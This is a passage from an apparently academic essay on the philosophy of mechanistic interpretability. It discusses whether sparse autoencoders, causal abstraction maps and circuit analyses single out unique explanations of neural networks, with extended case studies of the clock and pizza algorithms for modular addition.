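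Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws the broader conclusion that the norms governing a language model's outputs lie entirely with the people who use it. On this account, users decide whether an output is correct, and only people are accountable for it. Fenoglio argues that greater capability will not change this, because the rule-following argument shows that no fact about an isolated system determines its normative status. A model's false statement, on this account, is fluent text that nobody is entitled to rely on, rather than a failure of the model's reasoning.

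Kripke's argument supports only part of this. If it shows that nothing in an isolated language model makes an answer correct, it shows the same about an isolated person. To treat people and models differently, Fenoglio needs a further premise from the philosopher Robert Brandom, that a speaker has commitments only as a participant in a practice where others can challenge them and hold the speaker to them. People take part in such practices, and Fenoglio argues that language models do not, but leaves open whether future institutions could include them. This claim concerns how people treat these systems, so it needs evidence from social practice as well as an argument about rules. Even if people set every standard, users' reactions do not determine whether a model's outputs meet a given one. If the standard is addition, the answer 1 to 5558 + 4443 is wrong even if every user accepts it.

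## Do experiments single out one set of parts and one algorithm?

Even if Kripke's sceptic is right that nothing inside a network makes its answers correct, experiments may show which parts the network uses and which algorithm it runs. An explanation that passes the tests isn't enough for a realist, because rival explanations might pass them too. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues extend the term to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of evidence. Explanations that meet the same standard can differ in the parts they mention or in the algorithm they describe.

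### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features in patterns across neurons. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activity of a larger one. It contains a dictionary of n entries, each of which is a direction in the space of possible activity. Given some activity x, it assigns each entry a strength of zero or more and rebuilds the activity from the entries:

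x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is an entry of length 1 and fᵢ is its strength. In a common version, training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises strength, with a weight λ that the researcher sets, so that only a few entries are active for any one input. The researcher also sets n, which affects how general the entries are. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an entry and give the entry a label, such as "dogs".

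Suppose a network sees only pictures of poodles and beagles, equally often. Its activity consists of three values: the first is 1 for any dog, the second is 1 for poodles and the third is 1 for beagles. A poodle gives (1, 1, 0) and a beagle gives (1, 0, 1). The table compares three possible dictionaries. Its directions have not yet been scaled to length 1.

| Entries | Squared error per picture | Active entries per picture | Total strength |
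|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Poodle (1, 1, 0), beagle (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Dog (1, 0, 0), poodle traits (0, 1, 0), beagle traits (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the dictionary has room for one entry, training finds the typical dog. With room for two and a small λ, it finds one entry for each breed and none for dogs in general. Room for a third entry changes nothing, because a separate entry for dogs would raise the total strength from 1.41 to 2 without reducing the error. The network is the same in all three cases, but a researcher would report a feature for dogs only with the one-entry dictionary.

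The features in a larger dictionary are not necessarily more basic, either. The poodle entry in the example is narrower than the dog entry, but it is also a sum of two simpler directions, one for dogs and one for poodle traits. Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that real features can break into smaller ones in this way. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that sparse autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Researchers could choose the dictionary's size by description length, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest, but they would still have to decide that description length is the right thing to minimise.

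### Different features in the same subspace

The dictionary also depends on chance. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, and autoencoders trained on the same activity with different seeds can learn different entries. If a feature appears with one seed but not another, it is hard to argue that the network itself was organised around that feature.

Features that change between runs may still span the same subspace, which is a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. In the example, the poodle and beagle entries define a plane that contains every combination of them, including the typical dog and the direction (0, 1, −1), which separates poodles from beagles. One run might therefore find one pair of directions and another run a different pair, although both pairs span the same plane.

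In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with 96 seeds. For each run, they took the unstable entries, meaning those that rarely recurred, and found the few directions that captured most of the variation among them. They then measured how well one run's directions captured the variation among another run's unstable entries. The fit was close, so they concluded that the entries change mainly because each run mixes the directions of a shared subspace differently.

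This result supports realism about the subspace. The subspace's recurrence is informative because it has only a few dimensions; a subspace that included all possible activity would recur trivially. Hu and colleagues cite the result as a case where an explanation is stable at a higher level and unstable at a lower one. But the recurrence of the plane in the example doesn't single out any direction within it, so it doesn't establish that the network has learned the concept of a poodle, which is a claim about one direction.

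Under some conditions, the individual features are unique too. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) consider a network trained to classify inputs that depend on hidden factors, called latent variables. They prove that if the network has enough dimensions and training reaches the best possible solution, the part of its activity that matters for classification, h, is a linear function of the latents. That is, h = Az, where z lists the values of the latents and A is a matrix.

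They then assume that no input has more than k active latents. They also assume that A never maps a list with between 1 and 2k active latents to zero, which they call the spark condition. Suppose that two lists, z and z′, produced the same activity. Then A(z − z′) = 0. Each list has at most k active latents, so their difference has at most 2k, and the spark condition implies that the difference is zero. The lists are therefore identical, so only one set of active latents fits the activity.

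This argument takes A as given, but researchers usually have to learn it from the activity too, which requires data in which the latents occur in different combinations. In the dog example, no picture shows a dog that is neither a poodle nor a beagle, so the activity gives no reason to treat "dog" as a separate latent. Zhou and Klindt report that their predictions held on artificial data and on activity from vision models, language models and the visual cortex of macaques. They also prove that recovery generally fails when a network has too few dimensions for its task.

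Whether the latents are sparse and whether the spark condition holds depend on the data and the network, so on this account uniqueness is an empirical question. These conditions are hard to check for a large language model because nobody has a complete list of the latents behind ordinary text.

### Counting explanations of a tiny network

A unique set of parts would not guarantee a unique algorithm. To find out how many explanations can pass the usual tests, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could try nearly every candidate. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

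An example with only two hidden units, s and t, shows how one network can have more than one interpretation. The first unit, s, is the sum of the inputs. The second, t, is twice the amount by which s exceeds 0.5, or 0 if s is less than 0.5. The output is 3s − 2t, and anything above 0 counts as 1.

| Inputs | s | t | 3s − 2t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
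| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One could say that s records whether at least one input is 1, since s is then above 0, and that t records whether both are, since t is then above 1. On this account, the network would answer 1 when s is above 0 and t is not above 1. One could also reverse the roles, so that t records "at least one" and s records "both". Both accounts fit all four inputs and give the rule "at least one but not both", but they differ on which unit stores which fact.

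An intervention can decide between the original account and the reversed one. If we run the network on 0 and 0 but set s to 1, its value when one input is 1, the output becomes 3, which counts as 1. The original account predicts this answer, because the swap turns "at least one" into yes and leaves "both" as no. The reversed account predicts 0, because it implies that the swap changes neither fact. The original account also correctly predicts the result of every other swap. Causal tests can therefore reject an explanation that fits all the ordinary data.

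Méloux and colleagues found that such tests still leave many explanations. They followed two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. One, which they call "where-then-what", looks for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets its parts. They tested every possible circuit in the XOR network with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer, listing the logic gates that each neuron could consistently stand for. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

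The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for it inside the network. There are 56 ways to build XOR from "and", "or" and "not" in formulas small enough for this network. For example, "at least one but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" give the same answers through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to test two algorithms on every group of neurons. Both had mappings with a perfect score, 159 in total, not counting any mapping contained in a larger one.

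The researchers repeated the experiment with wider hidden layers. As the width increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts of interpretations and mappings are too low, because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits and never assigned a gate to more than one neuron.

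These conflicts are less serious when the explanations propose the same algorithm and differ only in where they put it. If one layer works out a value and the next copies it, a researcher can locate the value in either layer, and a realist can accept both answers. It is harder to accept two different algorithms with perfect scores, since each includes intermediate steps that the other lacks.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, which makes it unusually easy for many different explanations to fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. A network with a more demanding task may therefore have fewer rival explanations. But making the network larger does not seem to be enough to eliminate them. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from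 ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their part of the computation, so the whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

Méloux and colleagues think uniqueness may be unattainable even in principle. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

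### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The mappings in these small networks assign neurons directly to the steps of an algorithm. Researchers who study larger networks also use alignment maps that redescribe the activity first, for instance by rotating it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would follow if these maps could be as complicated as anyone liked. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, given five assumptions:

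- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs produce different activity at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activity that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

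The assumptions are fairly mild. Texts can be listed by length and then alphabetically. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer almost certainly satisfies the assumption about different inputs, if its values are exact real numbers. The assumption about outputs can fail for a model with a very large vocabulary, though it seems to hold well enough in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The inputs can be listed, so the states that a layer takes in ordinary runs can be listed too. The space of possible states is continuous and therefore much larger than any list, so the map can relabel the listed states in such a way that each new coordinate identifies the whole state by itself. Each variable of the algorithm can then have its own coordinate, because every coordinate contains enough information to work out the variable's value.

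The map must also give the right results under interchange interventions, which take one coordinate from one run and the rest from another. If the two runs had different states, the result is a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map can translate this combination back into any network state that is not already in use. Infinitely many states lead to each output, so the map can use one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, which makes every intervention succeed by construction.

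Suppose a network adds without using the schoolbook method. In that method, 11 + 22 has no carry from the units column but 15 + 27 does, so copying the carry from 15 + 27 into 11 + 22 should change the answer from 33 to 43. The map assigns this combination some activity that makes the network output 43. The network therefore passes the test even if no part of it computes carries, because the map already contains the carry's effect.

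### What the maps could learn

The theorem shows that these maps exist, but not that anyone can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity. The simplest used the neurons as they were, and the next allowed only linear changes such as rotations. The most complicated were invertible neural networks, which could be run backwards to turn altered coordinates back into activity.

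The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Whether the two sameness variables appeared to be present in the network's third layer depended on the choice of map. With linear maps, the three-gate algorithm's score dropped in that layer, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complicated maps, the algorithm scored over 80 percent even on untrained networks with random weights.

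The experiments failed to match some algorithms to the network. One candidate, which copied the first object and then worked out the answer in a single step, scored about 50 percent with every map, no better than guessing yes or no. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were too small, since the network's activity did seem to contain the information. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to find maps that, according to the theorem, had to exist.

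Sutter and colleagues found more striking results on language models. They used a task called indirect object identification, in which a model reads text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order in the second sentence as in the first, or in reverse. Here Kristi comes second and then first, so the order is reversed and the answer is the name that appeared first, Juana.

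The experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Only the two larger models tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With a non-linear map, however, the algorithm reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 percent on models of every size before any training. Untrained models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them. The result is evidence of a separate problem, which is that a sufficiently complicated map can presumably learn which activity makes a model produce each name, whatever the model does by itself.

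Training affected how complicated the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around step 3,000 of training.

| Map | Score on the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Linear | Close to perfect only after full training, rising roughly with the model's own accuracy |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect later in training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | High for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
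| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every stage, including before training |

We learn almost nothing about this model from the eight-layer map's perfect score, because the map scored the same when the model's weights were random. The fall in how complex the map had to be is more informative. The model changed so that a simple map was eventually enough, and a realist can reasonably take that change as evidence that the model acquired the algorithm or something close to it.

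### Triviality arguments

Philosophers had already argued over a simpler form of this problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the idea that a physical system implements a program whenever some mapping matches the system's states to the program's. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at noon, 12:01 and 12:02 are all different. If a program goes from state A to state B and back to A, we can map the rock's first and third states to A and its second to B. Under this mapping the rock has run the program, and under a different mapping it has run a different one. If such a mapping were enough, we would learn nothing about a system from being told that it implements a program, because the same would be true of everything else.

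David Chalmers answered in 1996, in *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?*, that the mapping must match each of the several components of a program's state to a separate part of the system, and that the causal relations between those parts must mirror the program's rules. A record of a rock's successive states does not meet this standard, because it doesn't identify such parts or show what would have happened if one of them had been different.

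Causal abstraction has similar requirements, and the theorem's maps meet them. The maps assign each variable its own coordinate and give the right result for every intervention built from actual runs. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, although Sutter and colleagues do not mention the earlier debate. Chalmers's answer still works if something limits what can count as a part. The theorem's coordinates are parts only because a map defines them that way.

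Geiger and colleagues accept the result. If researchers only want to control a network, even a contrived map is enough in principle, because it specifies what to change to get each effect the algorithm predicts. The network therefore implements all those algorithms in their minimal sense of "implements", and researchers need a further standard to select the ones that explain how it works.

### Limits on the maps

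An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. The theorem no longer applies if researchers allow only linear ones, and there is a good reason to expect linear features in networks. A layer typically begins by computing weighted sums of the values it receives, so a property that a weighted sum can recover is directly available to the next layer. This reason comes from how networks compute rather than from researchers' preferences.

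The evidence favours linear representations but is hard to assess. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But most of this research allows only linear maps, so researchers would probably have missed one. Small networks provide counterexamples. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues studied recurrent networks (which read their input one item at a time) that had learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of the networks' activity recorded which symbol had appeared, and its magnitude recorded the symbol's position, so a single linear map could not identify the third symbol.

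Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss an algorithm that the network uses, while an unrestricted map will find one that it doesn't use. Researchers cannot use a method that assumes representations are linear to test whether they are, but they can compare maps of different power on the same network. On the 410-million-parameter model, the linear score rose with the model's accuracy, while the eight-layer score was high throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, though they cannot justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

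Researchers had a similar debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a property that the network never uses. They proposed remedies such as measuring how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels, or the length of its description. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never settled. Experiments can show how much accuracy an extra layer in the map adds, but not how much is enough to justify the layer.

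Requiring maps to be simple also doesn't change the results on tiny networks, because the 159 perfect mappings in the XOR network involved no rotation or other redescription of the activity. To address this problem, Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give causal grounds for leaving anything out. This would be a stricter test, but nobody has shown that only one explanation would pass it.

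### Maps that work on new inputs

In the main experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the maps worked on new sentences. But when the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with a different set, it scored low. A map that merely stores suitable activity for each combination would fail in this way, because it would have nothing stored for the new names.

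Geiger and colleagues make this kind of failure central to their answer. They point out that researchers usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after more training, rather than to explain a fixed list of outputs. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, and she can tell up from down, she should also manage a pair of arrows. If she fails, we would conclude that she had learned something narrower. Similarly, a map that matches how a network works should still work when the network is given new names or symbols, but there is no reason to expect this of a contrived map.

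They also give a reason to expect simple algorithms to do well on this test. To handle new cases, a learner must exploit regularities in the task, and people use the same regularities to describe the task briefly. Some evidence suggests that networks begin to generalise at about the time such an algorithm replaces memorised answers.

This standard is less arbitrary than a limit on complexity, such as requiring maps to be linear or to have fewer than three layers. Any map can be tested, and experiments show which ones carry over to new inputs. But researchers still have to choose the new inputs. The map for indirect objects passes if "new" means new sentences about familiar people, and fails if it means new people. Even a good linear map might fail on sentences in another language. Each result is a finding about a stated range of inputs, but researchers decide how general that range should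 be, and their decision can change whether they conclude that the network contains the algorithm.

A failure may mean that the network uses the algorithm only for certain names. It may also mean, as with any low score, that the search missed the right map. Training the map on more varied data would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an algorithm, without asking which algorithm it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A researcher who learned that a large model works like a small one could then study only the small one.

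Their method, which they call Congruity, needs variants of each network that work in the same way. To make them, Sun and Toneva alter components that seem to play no part in the task. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal activity into another's. Each round of the test has two comparisons. One checks whether the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network, and the other does the same with the networks' roles reversed. If s is the number of times the answer is yes in n rounds, the score is

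1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant of the first network is no more likely than the second network to be close to the first. Each answer is then yes about half the time, so there will be about one yes per round, and s/n and the score will both be near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, there are two yeses per round and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for this and converted them into transformers. Four programs sorted the list and compared the result with the correct sequence, and two counted to detect duplicates. Each program had 100 variants with different architectures and weights, all at least 96 percent accurate. Pairs of networks that shared a program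 had high scores, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. All the networks had almost the same input-output behaviour, so the difference in scores came from how they worked.

Sun and Toneva also applied congruity to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia language models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes used one circuit and Pythia models used another. The congruity scores were mostly consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families were unexpectedly similar, and Sun and Toneva can only suggest possible reasons.

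This approach avoids part of the problem Méloux and colleagues found. If the same thousands of explanations fit two networks, a researcher can know that the networks work alike without knowing which explanation is best. Researchers using it still have to distinguish components that matter from those that don't. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took the relevant circuits from the earlier studies, and a different but equally accurate circuit might have produced different variants and perhaps different scores. They also measure similarity with linear transformations, so two networks that store the same variables in differently curved arrangements could look unrelated.

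Their definition also depends on a level of description. They use "interpretation" to mean an algorithm described at a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that defining equivalence without such a level had absurd consequences. Among the six programs, scores within the sorting group averaged 0.43, well below a perfect match but far above the 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the sorting networks are more alike than sorting and counting networks are. Whether a network that sorts upwards and one that sorts downwards have learned the same algorithm depends on whether the description of the algorithm includes the direction of the sort.

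## Have two networks that add learned the same algorithm?

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether two kinds of network share an algorithm for modular addition, which is addition that wraps round at a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The networks take two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and output the remainder after dividing their sum by p.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. This surprising result made the task a test case. The task is small enough to test on every input, so it was a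 good place to find out what had changed inside the network.

### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the network placed the numbers on circles. On one circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, the circle's frequency, determines how far apart consecutive numbers are. With k = 1, the numbers go round in order, as on a clock.

The position of a on the circle has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b has cos(wb) and sin(wb). The network combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

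cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the angle for a + b, so the network has added two angles by multiplying and adding coordinates. A third identity gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible. Wrong answers score less, but on a single circle some come very close to 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles. The right answer scores 1 on all of them, while a wrong answer that scores high on one circle usually scores low on another.

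The main network used five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five predicted scores accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's actual scores, and replacing the actual scores with this sum slightly improved its answers. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved performance.

They could also measure how much of the algorithm was present at earlier stages of training. The algorithm formed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low, and accuracy rose suddenly when the network lost the components that stored memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely in grokking. A realist can point out that the algorithm was developing inside the network before anyone could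 have inferred it from test scores.

### The pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the clock and described a second one. The networks in the paper added with p = 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, which calculates how much weight to give each input from the inputs themselves. The other had constant attention, which means that it always gave its two inputs equal weight.

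The constant-attention network also placed numbers on circles, but it then took the midpoint between the two positions. The midpoint's coordinates are

cos(w(a−b)/2)cos(w(a+b)/2) and cos(w(a−b)/2)sin(w(a+b)/2).

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different answers divide the disc into thin slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the method the pizza. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, which it can do with absolute values instead of multiplication. Its score for the answer c is

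|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The distance shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers.

If p = 59, k = 1, a = 20 and b = 45, the sum is 65, so the right answer modulo 59 is 6. The clock gives this answer cos(2π) = 1. The two inputs are 25 apart, so the pizza's extra factor is cos(25π/59), or about 0.24. The table also gives the totals for frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the three that Zhong and colleagues found in their constant-attention network.

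| | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (6), k = 1 | 1 | 0.237 |
| Best wrong answers (5 and 7), k = 1 | 0.994 | 0.236 |
| Right answer, k = 3, 17 and 44 | 3 | 1.90 |
| Best wrong answer, k = 3, 17 and 44 | 1.94 | 1.16 |

Both methods rank 6 first even with one circle, but under the pizza method its lead is so small that a little noise would reverse it, because 20 and 45 are almost opposite on that circle. With three circles, the lead is large enough to withstand that noise, because the two numbers are much closer together on most of the others.

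### How the researchers told them apart

Both networks answered correctly, so Zhong and colleagues had to compare more than their answers. One test checked whether a network multiplies its inputs, as the clock algorithm does, or averages them first. If it multiplies them, a small change to a's position usually affects the scores differently from the same change to b's, while if it averages them first, both changes have the same effect. On a measure of how similar the two effects are, which runs from −1 to 1, the constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33.

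Another test measured whether the score of the right answer depended on the distance between a and b, as the pizza algorithm's extra factor implies. The result is 0 if distance explains all the variation in that score and 1 if it explains none. The result was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

In the most direct test, the researchers removed every circle but one from the constant-attention network. Its accuracy fell to 33 percent, and it got every pair of numbers wrong when they were certain distances apart, as the pizza algorithm predicts. On single circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for about 75 percent. The ordinary network's accuracy with one circle did not depend on distance. With three circles, the ordinary network got every pair right, and the constant-attention network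 reached 91 percent accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks between these two extremes by mixing constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Most of the networks with circles were clearly either clocks or pizzas, with a sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to become clocks. The researchers suggest that networks near the boundary may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

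Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that learned the task, only 34 percent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 percent of deeper ones passed a strict test for circles. Some had arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of this task. The two findings may be compatible, because a network that uses several circles can fail the strict test if the tested directions mix them.

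### Numerical integration

The pizza network's middle layer receives the midpoint, which points along half the angle for a + b, and has to double that angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed by trying every input that the layer does this, but researchers could not say how until Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained it in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024).

They studied a constant-attention network whose middle layer has 512 neurons, most of which respond mainly to one of four frequencies. Each neuron has an input phase φ, the direction in which the midpoint must lie for the neuron to respond most strongly. It also has an output phase, which determines the answers it favours. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, and the neurons' phases were spread fairly evenly round the circle. Yip and colleagues recognised this as a method for calculating an area. For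 φ running from −π to π,

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor inside the integral is a neuron's response to the midpoint, ignoring the midpoint's distance from the centre. The second is the neuron's weight for the answer c. The right-hand side is proportional to the clock's score. A network with infinitely many neurons would compute the integral exactly. A real network approximates it by adding up the areas of rectangles under the curve, one for each neuron.

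For example, when a + b and c are both 0, the exact area is 0.67. Eight equally wide rectangles give 0.79, and sixteen give 0.69. The trained network has over a hundred neurons for each frequency and an error between 3 and 5 percent.

This explanation also resolved a puzzle about the network's label. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula fitted the network's complete scores better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit). This was because most neurons also had a weaker second wave at twice the main frequency. Doubling every angle brings opposite points together, so the second wave helps most where the pizza is weakest. For 20 and 45, where the pizza's factor is 0.24, the second wave adds 0.89 of its maximum contribution. Without the part of the neurons' response that produces this correction, the pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of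 0.99 against 0.85.

The network therefore has a pizza mechanism and roughly clock-like outputs. A researcher who compared only the outputs with the two formulas would have classified it as a clock.

### What an explanation is worth

Yip and colleagues also measured how much of the layer they had explained. They used compact proofs, the method that turns an explanation into a guarantee about a network's performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed the method on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most.

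The table compares three proofs of these networks' accuracy. The first runs the networks on all 16.8 million inputs, and the other two use progressively more of the explanation. Gross and colleagues approximated a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the outputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
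| The division of the network into three separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| An account of what happens within the paths | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. If the explanation treats a small component as noise, the proof must assume that component takes whatever values would do the most damage. Many small components can together ruin the guarantee even if they hardly affect the real network. Gross and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

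For the pizza network, Yip and colleagues derived an upper bound on the integration error from the weights alone, without running all the inputs. The bound is 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency, far above the true error of 3 to 5 percent, because they could not efficiently calculate how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. Any bound below 100 percent still shows that the explanation is informative, whereas the earlier description of the layer offered no way to bound the error with less computation than trying every input. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. Among these 100, the integration error was below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies.

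Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the method can evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation, so researchers could in principle use it to compare a detailed account of a network with a more abstract one.

### One abstract algorithm for both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza networks carry out the same algorithm in different ways. They model this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people replace one large modular sum with several small ones.

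Suppose we want 7 + 12 modulo 15. Since 15 = 3 × 5, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 instead. Modulo 3, the numbers 7 and 12 become 1 and 0, so the answer has remainder 1 and must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. Modulo 5, they become 2 and 2, so the answer has remainder 4 and must be 4, 9 or 14. Mathematicians call these sets cosets, and only 4 is in both.

The method does not work for 59, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors except 1. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. On the circle with k = 17, neighbouring numbers differ by 7, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. The five numbers centred on 6 are 51, 58, 6, 13 and 20. On the circle with k = 3, neighbours differ by 20, and the five centred on 6 are 25, 45, 6, 26 and 46. Again, only 6 is in both sets.

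Real neurons respond to wider ranges than this, and most strongly in the middle of each range, so the network adds up degrees of support instead of eliminating numbers. In the table of scores above, the clock's highest-scoring wrong answers with three frequencies are 26 and 45, which are next to 6 on the k = 3 circle.

In the proposed algorithm, the network uses a few frequencies, has neurons detect which approximate coset contains the answer for each frequency, and chooses the number with the most total support. The algorithm doesn't specify whether the network multiplies coordinates or takes midpoints. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard method for searching a network of links, which is still the same method when programmers implement it with different data structures.

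They tested this account on transformers of both kinds and on networks without attention, each with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly all neurons fitted a simple formula, a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency. Across a wide range of training settings, the networks kept their accuracy when the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with the formula's values.

The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. By McCracken and colleagues' theorem, when p = 59, five random frequencies are enough to give a 90 percent chance that the right answer beats every other by at least a tenth of its own score. If p is a hundred times larger, nine are enough. The number of frequencies that networks learned did grow roughly with the logarithm of p. But one-layer networks that could not adjust how they represented the input numbers used every available frequency,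 and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

They had expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever p had suitable factors. For p = 66, networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. But they often learned just one such frequency alongside others that don't give exact cosets, and the neurons behaved alike in both cases. So the comparison with the theorem is fairly loose. A network that adds up waves at several well-chosen frequencies will fit the proposed algorithm almost regardless of how it computes the waves. The description therefore covers many networks, but it cannot predict which pairs a damaged network will get wrong.

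### Does the clock exist?

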